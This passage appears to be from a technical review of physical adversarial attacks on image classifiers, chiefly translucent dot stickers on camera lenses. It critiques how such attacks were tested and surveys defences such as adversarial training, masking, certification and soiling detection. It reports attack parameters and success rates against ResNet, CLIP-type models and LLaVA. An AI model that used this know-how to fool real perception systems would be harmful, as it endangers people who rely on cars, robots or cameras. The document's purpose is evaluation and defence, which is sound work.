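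One target label in the physical test was "space bar", which ImageNet treats as a separate class although it is part of a keyboard. The classifier might well give this label to a close-up of a keyboard with no sticker on the lens, and the label would be partly right. A high success rate for this target is therefore weaker evidence that the attack works than the same rate for an unrelated object.

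### Clean and random controls

A sticker can cause errors even if its dots are not optimised, so a test needs at least two controls. One is a recording through a clean lens, to measure how often the classifier fails without a sticker. The other is a recording through a sticker with random dots, to measure how much obstruction alone raises the error rate. Li and colleagues report neither for their videos.

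Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, handle ordinary failures by subtracting them. Their measure for untargeted attacks is

attack gain = failure rate with the attack − failure rate without it

For the keyboard photographs, the attack raised the failure rate from 15% to 52%, a gain of 37 percentage points. For the videos, the failure rate with the sticker is 73%, but the gain is uncertain because it depends on the classifier's unknown accuracy on clean webcam images. The gain would be 58 points if that accuracy were 85%, and 33 points if it were 60%.

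Attack gain includes the effect of obstruction, so it doesn't replace the random control. With Zolfi and colleagues' lens patch, for example, random shapes made the detector miss half as many stop signs as optimised shapes did.

The share can be even larger. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) designed opaque patches that hide cars from a detector in aerial photographs. They also tested random patches of the same size in the same places. The table gives the detector's average precision in the digital test, which was 56.2% without a patch.

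| Position of the patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Share of the drop that a random patch also causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.0% | 6.0% | 72% |
| Around the car | 27.3% | 7.5% | 59% |
| On two sides of the car | 39.7% | 10.9% | 37% |

Woo and Lee conclude that the drop comes mainly from the optimised patterns rather than from simple obstruction. For the roof patch, these figures suggest the opposite. Woo and Lee prefer to measure the average reduction in the detector's confidence that a box contains an object. By that measure, the random roof patch achieved a 29% reduction and the optimised one 73%, which fits their conclusion better.

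Which patch design is better also depends on which of the two measures is used. Woo and Lee found that simulating weather during optimisation made patches worse, because those patches lowered confidence less. But average precision was lower with the weather-trained patch in all three positions, which means that those patches hid more cars. Testers should therefore choose their main measure in advance, and it should be the one closest to the harm in question. For a classifier that controls something, this is usually the label it outputs, not its confidence.

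Swapping the stickers is another useful control for a targeted attack. If the sticker designed for "mouse" produces that label in half the frames, and an equally strong sticker designed for a different label almost never does, the particular arrangement of dots must be responsible. Random dots are a less demanding comparison because they may disturb the classifier less overall. Li and colleagues could have run the swap with the stickers they had already printed.

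### What a thousand frames are worth

A video of 1,000 frames contains much less information than 1,000 separate photographs. At 30 frames per second it lasts 33 seconds, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the classifier usually gives them the same label.

Suppose the results of two frames that are k frames apart have a correlation of r^k. Then n frames are worth roughly

n · (1 − r) / (1 + r)

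independent ones. With r = 0.9, 1,000 frames are worth about 53. For a success rate of 52.5%, the 95% confidence interval would then run from 39% to 66%, whereas treating the frames as independent gives 49% to 56%. The correlation of 0.9 is only an illustration, but anyone with the videos could measure the real one.

Even the wider interval applies only to filming the same object in the same way for longer. To estimate how well the attack works on a new object with a new sticker, it is better to count each video as one sample. The lowest, highest and average rates of the five videos imply a standard deviation of at least 6 points. The 95% margin for the average is then at least 8 points either way, so the videos support no summary more precise than "about half the frames". This margin also assumes that the objects and labels were selected at random, and Li and colleagues don't say that they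 were.

The order of the errors also matters. A classifier that is wrong in every second frame and one that is wrong for 17 seconds straight both have an error rate of about 50%. A program that takes the most common label of the last ten frames might correct many scattered errors but would not correct the long run. So a report on a video test should include the length of the longest run of wrong labels as well as the error rate.

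### Were the test photographs new?

Li and colleagues searched for their dots on 1,000 photographs of each object. They do not give the size of the test set or make clear whether it overlapped with those 1,000. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50 photographs per label. Any percentage calculated from 50 photographs is a multiple of 2%, so neither 85% nor 49.6% can come from that set alone.

Testing the attack on the photographs used to choose the dots would overstate its success rate, because the search would have picked dots that happen to suit them. The effect is probably small here, because an overlay with only twelve coordinates and six colours can't be tailored much to individual pictures among a thousand. On the pessimistic assumption that the search picked a setting that looked four standard errors better than it was, a true rate of 30% would appear as about 36%.

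The videos don't have this problem because they show real objects that were not in the search photographs, and the stickers still worked in about half the frames. Whether the digital tests used separate photographs therefore matters more for the exact digital percentages than for the conclusion that the attack works on new objects.

### Newer classifiers and other cameras

All the 2019 results come from ResNet-50, the model Li and colleagues designed the dots for. The physical results all come from the webcam they had used for calibration.

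There appears to be no published test of a printed dot sticker on a vision transformer or a CLIP-type model, and no repeat of the experiment with another camera. The closest work to a direct retest is a programmer's re-implementation on GitHub of the attack by Li and colleagues, which the programmer describes as very limited. It demonstrates the method on one picture of a street sign. Before the attack, the classifier assigns "street sign" about 85 times the probability of its second choice, "water tower". This example can show that the code runs, but one picture is not enough to estimate how often the attack succeeds.

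Zolfi and colleagues used a patch of translucent shapes on a different webcam to mislead an object detector, a different kind of model, but they designed the patch from scratch for that purpose. The evidence for newer classifiers comes from other kinds of perturbation.

Results so far are mixed on whether vision transformers are less sensitive to local obstruction than convolutional models such as ResNet-50. They might be, because a transformer divides a picture into small squares and shares information among all of them, while a convolutional model builds up its answer from local patterns. Nara and Matsui's pen strokes fooled a transformer less often than ResNet-50, but Chen and colleagues' opaque shapes were almost equally effective against both kinds of model. *Vision Transformers* (2025) found that patches made for older, convolutional detectors also fool transformer classifiers. It leaves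 physical tests and comparisons with random noise to future work.

CLIP-type models learn to match pictures with captions. They classify a picture by comparing it with a short text for each label and choosing the best match. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked four of these models with an overlay quite similar to a lens dot. The overlay is a coloured triangle with an opacity of 0.5, which represents a patch of projected light. Nine numbers describe its position, size, shape and colour. At the largest size allowed, it covers about 5% of a square picture.

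In *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked the same models with rendered rain and uneven lighting. Their renderer first alpha-blends a layer of rain into the photograph, with one opacity for the whole picture. It then multiplies the brightness by a map of Gaussian spots, which have the same profile as a printed dot with a falloff exponent of 1.

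Both studies used the same 300 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The table shows how many each model still classified correctly.

| Model | Clean | Coloured triangle | Rain and lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 29% | 35% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 23% | 42% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 36% | 58% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 11% | 54% |

So these models can fail badly under smooth, partly transparent overlays. These figures can't be used to predict how well a sticker would work, because both attacks had a much easier task. The search could try up to 10,000 triangles on each photograph, and it stopped at the first wrong label of any kind. A sticker has to produce one particular label on all photographs with the same dots. Neither study compared its attack with random triangles or random rain, so we don't know what share of the errors was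 due to the optimisation.

Low opacity may also limit how often a sticker succeeds. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the success rate was low at opacities below 0.3, the value in Li and colleagues' illustration, and rose substantially at 0.5. The comparison is rough, though, because there are six dots and they are much larger than the triangles.

The attack also worked on larger systems that use a CLIP-type model to process pictures. Triangles made for the image encoder alone cut LLaVA-1.5's accuracy in answering questions about pictures from 68% to 24%, as judged by GPT-4. LLaVA-1.5 and the four CLIP models date from 2021 to 2023, so the multimodal models of 2026 may well do better.

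Zhao and colleagues also made real triangles of light with a flashlight, a paper cut-out and coloured plastic. They filmed the scenes for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod and counted the misclassified frames. OpenAI CLIP, the most vulnerable model in the digital test, was among the harder ones to fool in these videos, while EVA-CLIP, the most robust in the digital test, was among the easier ones. This comparison uses only a few example videos in which hardly anything moves, so the frames are even less independent than in a video from a moving camera. Still, it suggests that the classifier with the best digital score may not be the safest behind a real overlay.

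### Does anyone notice the dots?

Li and colleagues consider the dots inconspicuous, while He and colleagues call the sticker conspicuous, but neither group tested this on observers. Li and colleagues knew where each dot was, which makes it hard to judge what a stranger would see, and they had an interest in finding the dots inconspicuous.

Tests with human observers are not unusual in this field. Wei and colleagues mention a traffic-sign attack whose designers ran a user study to check how noticeable their patches were. A similar study of a lens sticker should use video, because a dot that stays still while the scene moves may be much easier to see than the same dot in a single frame.

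The first question should be open, such as "What did you see?", because asking about spots makes people look for them. Observers should then say whether anything was wrong with the picture and, if so, whether they think the cause was dirt, a fault or tampering. Some clips should be filmed through a clean lens and some through a dusty one, because otherwise a person who reports a problem in every clip would seem very good at detecting stickers.

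A standard way to allow for such guesses is to compute

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If observers report a problem in 60% of clips with a sticker and 20% of clips with ordinary dust, d′ is 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1. A value of 0 would mean that they can't tell the sticker from dust.

Even if none of 20 observers notices the dots, the true share of people who would notice them could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The study should also ask people to name the object, since the attack is only interesting if they still can. A separate test should check whether people who clean or service cameras notice the dots on the lens itself.

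### Mapping where an attack works

A single success rate depends on which views the researchers filmed. If they mostly kept the keyboard in the middle of the frame, the rate is weak evidence about keyboards near the edge. Yuan and Zhang therefore map how an attack's success varies with distance, angle and other conditions. They photograph a real scene from many positions, reconstruct it as a three-dimensional cloud of translucent spots, insert the patch and render the scene from new viewpoints.

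They checked the method against real photographs of patches on seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book. They took an average of about 305 photographs per object and rendered the same views. An attack succeeded if the classifier, a vision transformer, gave the label the attacker had chosen. They also tested the usual shortcut of distorting the patch to fit the view and pasting it onto the picture. The table shows the success rates for some of the conditions.

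| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photographs | Reconstructed scene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| under 1 m | over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m | over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| over 3 m | under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| all conditions | | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

The pasted patch gave an average only six points too high, but it was wrong by 60 points for close views from the side. Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% consistency between the reconstruction and the real photographs, but this figure compares only the overall averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. The reconstruction overestimated the success rate by 15 to 17 points beyond 3 metres, so they base their main conclusions on shorter distances.

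After this check, they rendered 2,457 views of each of 87 other scenes. Targeted attacks worked best near the view the patch was designed for and became much less effective as the camera moved away. Including random changes of position, angle and size in the optimisation considerably widened the range of views over which the attacks worked. Including only blur and camera noise hardly helped.

Lens dots would need a different version of this test. The dots look the same from every viewpoint, so they should be drawn flat over the rendered picture, which would be wrong for a patch on an object. The test would vary the keyboard's position in the frame, its size, its angle and the light. Each view would also have an exact counterpart without the dots, which filming can't provide.

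Reconstruction doesn't remove the need to film, because Yuan and Zhang list lighting, motion blur and the camera's processing among the things they leave out. Lighting is probably the most important of these for lens dots.

Woo and Lee's results show that digital tests can also rank designs wrongly. In their digital test, strips around the car reduced the detector's confidence by 86%, and a roof patch reduced it by 73%. With printed patches in a side street, the order reversed. The roof patch reduced confidence by 66% to 80%, and the strips reduced it by 57% and 25% in the two cases tested. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on exact placement relative to the car, whereas the roof patch moves with it. The experiment covered one detector and three cars. The table of physical results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so those measurements may not be new.

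The same could happen with the number of dots. Ten dots worked better than one in the digital test, but each printed dot adds its own colour and position errors. Li and colleagues' physical results do not show when adding more dots stops helping.

### An adequate test

A new test of a dot sticker should meet these requirements:

- **Separate data.** Choose the dots on one set of photographs and test them on objects and places that were not in it. Fix the stickers, the labels and the main measure before filming.
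- **Controls.** Film every object through a blank clear sheet, about ten stickers with random dots of the same number, size and colours, a sticker designed for a different label, and the sticker under test. Repeat the same camera movement each time.
- **Enough recordings.** Use at least 20 different objects of the class and count each as one sample. If the effect varies between objects with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% margin is about 9 points.
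- **Varied conditions.** Include indoor and outdoor light, a bright window in view, several distances, and objects near the edge of the frame. Remove the sticker and put it back on by hand several times.
- **Several models and cameras.** Test ResNet-50 for comparison with 2019, a vision transformer, a CLIP-type model and a current multimodal model. Use at least one camera for which nobody calibrated the dots. Report results for the model the attacker optimised against separately from results for the others.
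- **Full results.** Give the shares of correct, chosen and other labels for each sticker and condition, the longest run of wrong labels, and confidence intervals based on recordings rather than frames.
- **Observers.** Have people who know nothing about the attack watch the videos, name the objects and report anything unusual, with clean and dusty lenses for comparison.

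## Which defences work against translucent overlays?

No published work appears to test a defence against printed dots on a lens. Zolfi and colleagues did not test one against their translucent patch, and left anomaly detection and active sensor checks to future work. The closest measurements involve raindrops, coloured films and scratches.

### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training adds attacked pictures to a classifier's training. At each step, an attack finds the perturbation p that raises the loss most with the current weights w, and the training program then adjusts the weights to lower that loss. For photographs x with correct labels y, the goal is to minimise

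average over x of [ maximum over allowed p of loss(f_w(p(x)), y) ]

How well adversarial training protects a classifier depends heavily on which perturbations are allowed in training. Most work allows any small pixel changes under a norm limit, but Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) found in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* that this gives poor protection against physical attacks. They tested digital versions of two such attacks, one using patterned eyeglass frames that covered 6.5% of a face photograph and the other using stickers on stop signs. Against strong attacks, the best networks trained this way classified fewer than 40% of the faces and fewer than 50% of the stop signs correctly.

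These networks resisted the kind of attack they had trained on. One still recognised 74% of faces under pixel changes of up to 8/255, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. They did worse against the physical attacks because the training attack was too different.

Wu and colleagues therefore trained on opaque rectangles instead. Their program slides a plain grey rectangle over the photograph to find where the loss is highest, then chooses the rectangle's pattern by gradient descent. The rectangles covered about 10% of a face photograph and 5% of a traffic sign photograph.

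After this training, the network classified over 90% of the attacked stop signs correctly. The test used only 40 pictures, so a 90% result has a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 96%. The network still recognised every clean stop sign, and its accuracy on all traffic signs was about 95%, compared with 98.7% for the ordinary network. It did clearly better than the other methods against eyeglass frames, and it resisted patches covering up to 20% of a face photograph.

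No one appears to have tested a rectangle-trained classifier on translucent overlays. Such a classifier can learn to rely on the 90% or more of the picture that the rectangle leaves untouched. Large dots leave much less untouched, but the scene remains visible through them. To resist them, a classifier must tolerate tinted colours and weaker contrast over large areas, which it doesn't learn from training on opaque rectangles. Some of the robustness may carry over, but Wu and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that it will.

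Adversarial training on small pixel changes doesn't seem to help against translucent overlays. Liu, Lu and colleagues attacked two versions of the network Inception-ResNet-v2 with generated raindrops. The attack fooled the ordinary version on 89.7% of photographs and the adversarially trained version on 89.5%.

### Training with the overlay renderer

A more direct approach is to use the overlay renderer during training and allow only overlays that a real camera could record. For printed dots, each training step could start from a few random stickers, improve their positions and colours by gradient descent, and then update the classifier's weights. Running the full grid search for dots at each step would be far too slow. The stickers should also vary in radius and opacity, because the defender doesn't know how the attacker's dots will look through the lens.

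Nobody seems to have tried training a classifier on photographs with dots added, but there are tests with three other overlays. Liu, Lu and colleagues added generated raindrops to half of the training photographs. The table shows the results before and after this training.

| Photographs | Accuracy without drops | Fooled by generated drops | Fooled by real drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-style | 76.1% → 73.4% | 64.5% → 29.0% | 92% → 69% |
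| Chinese traffic signs | 98.1% → 99.7% | 72.6% → 18.2% | 54% → 27% |
| German traffic signs | 97.5% → 99.0% | 66.6% → 23.5% | 59% → 37% |

This is the best evidence that training on rendered overlays helps against real ones. The benefit was smaller for real drops than for generated ones, as expected if the generator doesn't reproduce real drops perfectly. The real drops were also positioned randomly, so an attacker who could choose their positions might still fool the trained network.

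Hu and Shi trained ResNet-50 on the photographs to which they had applied 27 coloured films, and report more than 95% accuracy on pictures with films. However, the original network was only 86% accurate on the same photographs without film. A film should make a photograph harder to classify, so the trained network had probably seen the test photographs during training. Hu and Shi describe no separate test set, and they did not search for new films that fool the trained network.

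He and colleagues retrained the distance estimator md4all for ten passes through the data, adding random scratches to half of the pictures, and then optimised new scratches against the retrained model. The table gives the average change in a car's estimated distance.

| Light | Direction | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | nearer | −15.7% | −13.5% |
| Day | farther | +11.5% | +11.4% |
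| Night | nearer | −32.4% | −33.5% |
| Night | farther | +23.0% | +20.2% |

The training gave almost no protection, and it increased the model's average error on clean night pictures from 13.9% to 19.8%. He and colleagues call this adversarial training, but they trained on random scratches rather than the most harmful ones. In their earlier tests, random scratches had much less effect than optimised ones, so the model may rarely have encountered a harmful scratch during training. Their result is good evidence against relying on random overlays, but training on optimised ones might still work.

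### Finding and masking a patch

Many defences against opaque patches try to cover the patch before classifying the picture. In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) do this without knowing where the patch is. For 28-by-28-pixel pictures and patches of up to 5 by 5 pixels, they slide a 7-by-7 mask over the picture and classify it at each of the mask's 484 positions. Wherever the patch is, the mask covers it completely at a 3-by-3 block of neighbouring positions, so the attacker can't influence those nine classifications.

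In the simplest version, each 3-by-3 block votes for a label if all nine answers agree. The program accepts a label if all the votes are for it, and raises an alarm if the votes differ. If every block votes for the correct label on a clean picture, a patch can change some of the votes, but the block that covers it will still vote for the correct label, so the program will never accept a wrong one. This is a certificate, a proof that no attack of the specified kind can succeed on that picture.

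The classifier has to work well on partly covered pictures, so McCoyd and colleagues trained theirs on such pictures. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) takes this further by covering each training picture with two masks from the set that the defence uses. In half the cases, it draws one of the two from the centre of the picture.

Other methods locate the patch first. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch, then extends the marked area to a full square. The square is guaranteed to cover the patch if the network marks few enough pixels wrongly. Blacking out this area raised an object detector's average precision under attack from 14.4% to 45.0%, close to its 49.0% on clean pictures. With photographs of printed patches, the defence reduced the attack's success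 rate from 8.0% to 2.2%.

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) protects a model that controls a robot arm. It looks for regions that attract an unusual amount of the model's attention, tries several local edits and keeps one that reduces this attention without making the robot's next action less certain. In the main comparison, the robot under attack completed 53% of its attempts with the defence and none without it.

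All these methods rely on the attack affecting a limited region. McCoyd and colleagues' patches covered about 3% of the picture. A dot with a radius of 40 pixels covers

π · 40² = 5,027 pixels

or 10% of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Six dots that don't overlap cover 60%, so masking them would remove most of the scene.

Even this understates the problem, because a soft dot extends beyond its radius. With a falloff exponent of 1, only 63% of a dot's total opacity lies within 40 pixels of its centre. A white dot with a maximum opacity of 0.3 can change a black pixel by at least one brightness level up to 83 pixels from its centre, so a mask that removes all visible traces of the dot has to hide 43% of the picture.

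Masking also wastes information, because 70% of the scene's light still gets through at the centre of such a dot. A mask that covers one dot leaves the other five in place. Even if the dots were small, a defence with 484 mask positions would have to test about 17 trillion combinations of six masks.

### What a certificate would have to cover

A certificate against lens dots would have to cover a range of overlay parameters instead of a region of the picture. For a photograph x with the correct label y, it would have to prove that

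f(π(x; θ)) = y for every θ in Θ

Here θ describes the overlay completely, and Θ is the set of overlays that an attacker could make. Θ would include every position in the picture, every printable colour, and every radius, opacity and falloff exponent that the lens can produce.

Testing many overlays cannot prove that a classifier is robust, because an overlay between the tested settings might still fool it. A norm-based certificate could rule this out. On the 5-pixel grid that Li and colleagues used, the centre of a dot is never more than about 3.5 pixels from the nearest grid point. Moving a dot with a radius of 40 pixels and an opacity of 0.3 that far changes a pixel by at most 0.023, about three quarters of the usual 8/255 limit. One could therefore render the dot at every grid point in each of the ten colours, and prove that no pixel changes of up to 0.023 alter the label of any of the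 20,250 resulting pictures.

That might be feasible for one dot of known size and opacity. Six dots have far too many combinations to check, and the changes from moving several dots can add up.

A simpler approach is to ignore the dot's shape. A dot with an opacity of up to 0.3 can change a pixel of value x to anything between 0.7x and 0.7x + 0.3. A proof for all combinations of pixel values in these ranges would cover any single dot, but it would also cover fine noise almost five times as strong as the 8/255 limit allows. No lens overlay could produce such noise, and a classifier might fail on it while resisting every real dot. A practical certificate would need to use the fact that dots are smooth.

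### Cleaning up the picture

If the defender knows the overlay's combined opacity A and colour contribution C at each pixel, recovering the scene is simple in principle:

x = (I − C) / (1 − A)

The division also amplifies camera noise. Under one dot with an opacity of 0.3, the noise grows by a factor of 1.4, and under six overlapping dots, by a factor of 8.5. Rounding and saturation cause further errors.

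The defender usually has to estimate the overlay or train a network to remove it. *NAPPure* (2025) describes an attacked image as a function of the clean image and a limited set of parameters, and tries to reverse that function. One of its examples is an opaque patch with an unknown pattern, position and size. Replacing the patch's binary mask with an alpha mask would give the formula for a translucent dot, so the method could probably be extended to lens stickers.

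Li and Cao built a network that removes dirt, raindrops and muddy water from a single photograph, and updates itself on each new picture to adapt to the dirt in it. But a picture that looks clean to a person can still fool a classifier, and an attacker who knows about the network could optimise the sticker against the network and the classifier together.

He et al. tested six ready-made image-processing methods on images with rendered scratches. The table shows the average change in a car's estimated distance at night when the scratches were designed to make the car look farther away.

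| Method | Purpose | Remaining change |
|---|---|---|
| None | | +23.0% |
| Zero-DCE | brightening dark pictures | +22.6% |
| NAFNet | removing noise | +22.2% |
| Flare7K++ | removing flare | +21.5% |
| MFDNet | removing flare | +19.6% |
| CLAHE | increasing local contrast | +16.9% |
| Retinexformer | brightening dark pictures | +15.9% |

Retinexformer seems to work best, but it also made cars in clean pictures appear 7.8% farther away. The two changes add up to 23.7%, so the attacked car appeared about as far away as it did without processing. CLAHE strengthened the opposite attack, increasing the apparent shift towards the camera from 32.4% to 37.8%.

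Flare removal worked much better by day, when only 30% to 45% of the shift remained. At night, Flare7K++ left parts of the streaks in place, and MFDNet also removed real lights, including the car's headlights. Both slow distance estimation, from 14.6 milliseconds per frame to about 50 with MFDNet and about 170 with Flare7K++. He and colleagues do not report optimising new scratches against any of these methods, so an attacker who prepared for them might do better.

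These results say little about dots, which look nothing like flare. Increasing the contrast might even make faint dots stronger.

### Looking for marks that don't move

A lens overlay stays in place while the scene moves, so it is easier to detect across several frames than in a single one, but only if the frames are compared in the right way.

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) compares a detector's outputs for two frames half a second apart. The average squared difference was 25.5 for two clean frames and 46.9 when only one frame contained a patch. This works for a patch on an object that has just come into view. A sticker on the lens appears in both frames, so it doesn't increase the difference in this way.

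Many tamper alarms have the same limitation. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a monitor that checks for a loss of texture or an abrupt change in brightness. On one set of surveillance videos, it detected 67% of the covered-lens cases it was designed for, but only 1.6% of those outside its scope. Faint dots would probably also be outside its scope, since they preserve most of the texture. The monitor raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of ordinary video, but that is too short to rule out several a day.

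A better method for dots would be to collect statistics for each pixel over many frames. If the clean scene has a mean m and a standard deviation s at some pixel, the overlay changes them to

mean = (1 − A) · m + C

standard deviation = (1 − A) · s

An opacity of 0.3 therefore reduces the variation by 30%. With 100 independent frames, the standard error of a measured standard deviation is about 7%, so the drop should be clear even at a single pixel. The program could estimate A and C by comparing the pixel with its surroundings, and could also use these estimates to remove the dot from the picture.

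This proposal is based on the blending formula and has not been tested against stickers. It should work best on a moving camera. A fixed camera keeps recording the same background, and even a car's camera usually records sky at the top of the image and road at the bottom. The different statistics of sky and road could hide a faint dot or cause a false alarm.

Car manufacturers already need to detect dirty lenses. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) notes that transparent dirt is particularly hard to detect because the background shows through, and suggests using its persistence over time. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) divides the picture into tiles and estimates how much of each is dirty. Such systems could be trained to find stickers, but *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) names a shortage of data as a common obstacle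 even for ordinary dirt.

### Comparing cameras

A sticker on one lens doesn't affect the camera next to it. If the classifier labels one camera's image "mouse" and the other's "keyboard", the disagreement is a reason to distrust both labels. *AD²* (2026) proposes a trained detector that checks for inconsistencies between three overlapping cameras and between successive frames. For a lens sticker, comparing cameras should be more useful than comparing frames, since the sticker's dots don't change from one frame to the next.

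A scratch over one lens was enough to corrupt the distances from He and colleagues' stereo camera, so the system has to compare the pictures before it combines them. An attacker with enough time could also put stickers on both lenses. A laser scanner or radar would check distances more independently, though it would be less useful for telling a keyboard from a mouse. He and colleagues did not test one.

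### Cleaning and inspection

Soiling detectors usually trigger a cleaning system. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) describes cleaning as complementary to making the vision software more robust. According to *SoilingNet* (2019), cars with less automation only warn the driver, and some phones prompt their owners to wipe the lens.

Cleaning can also help distinguish dirt from tampering. A water spray will remove most mud, but probably not an adhesive sheet and certainly not a scratch. If the same marks remain after cleaning, the system could stop relying on that camera and request an inspection.

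He and colleagues conclude that an effective defence probably has to examine the optical path itself. To find dots, a mechanic could photograph a plain black card and a plain white one through the lens. The two pictures would differ less wherever something blocks the light, as in Gu and colleagues' measurements of a dirty lens. To reveal scratches, the mechanic should also move a small lamp across the camera's field of view.
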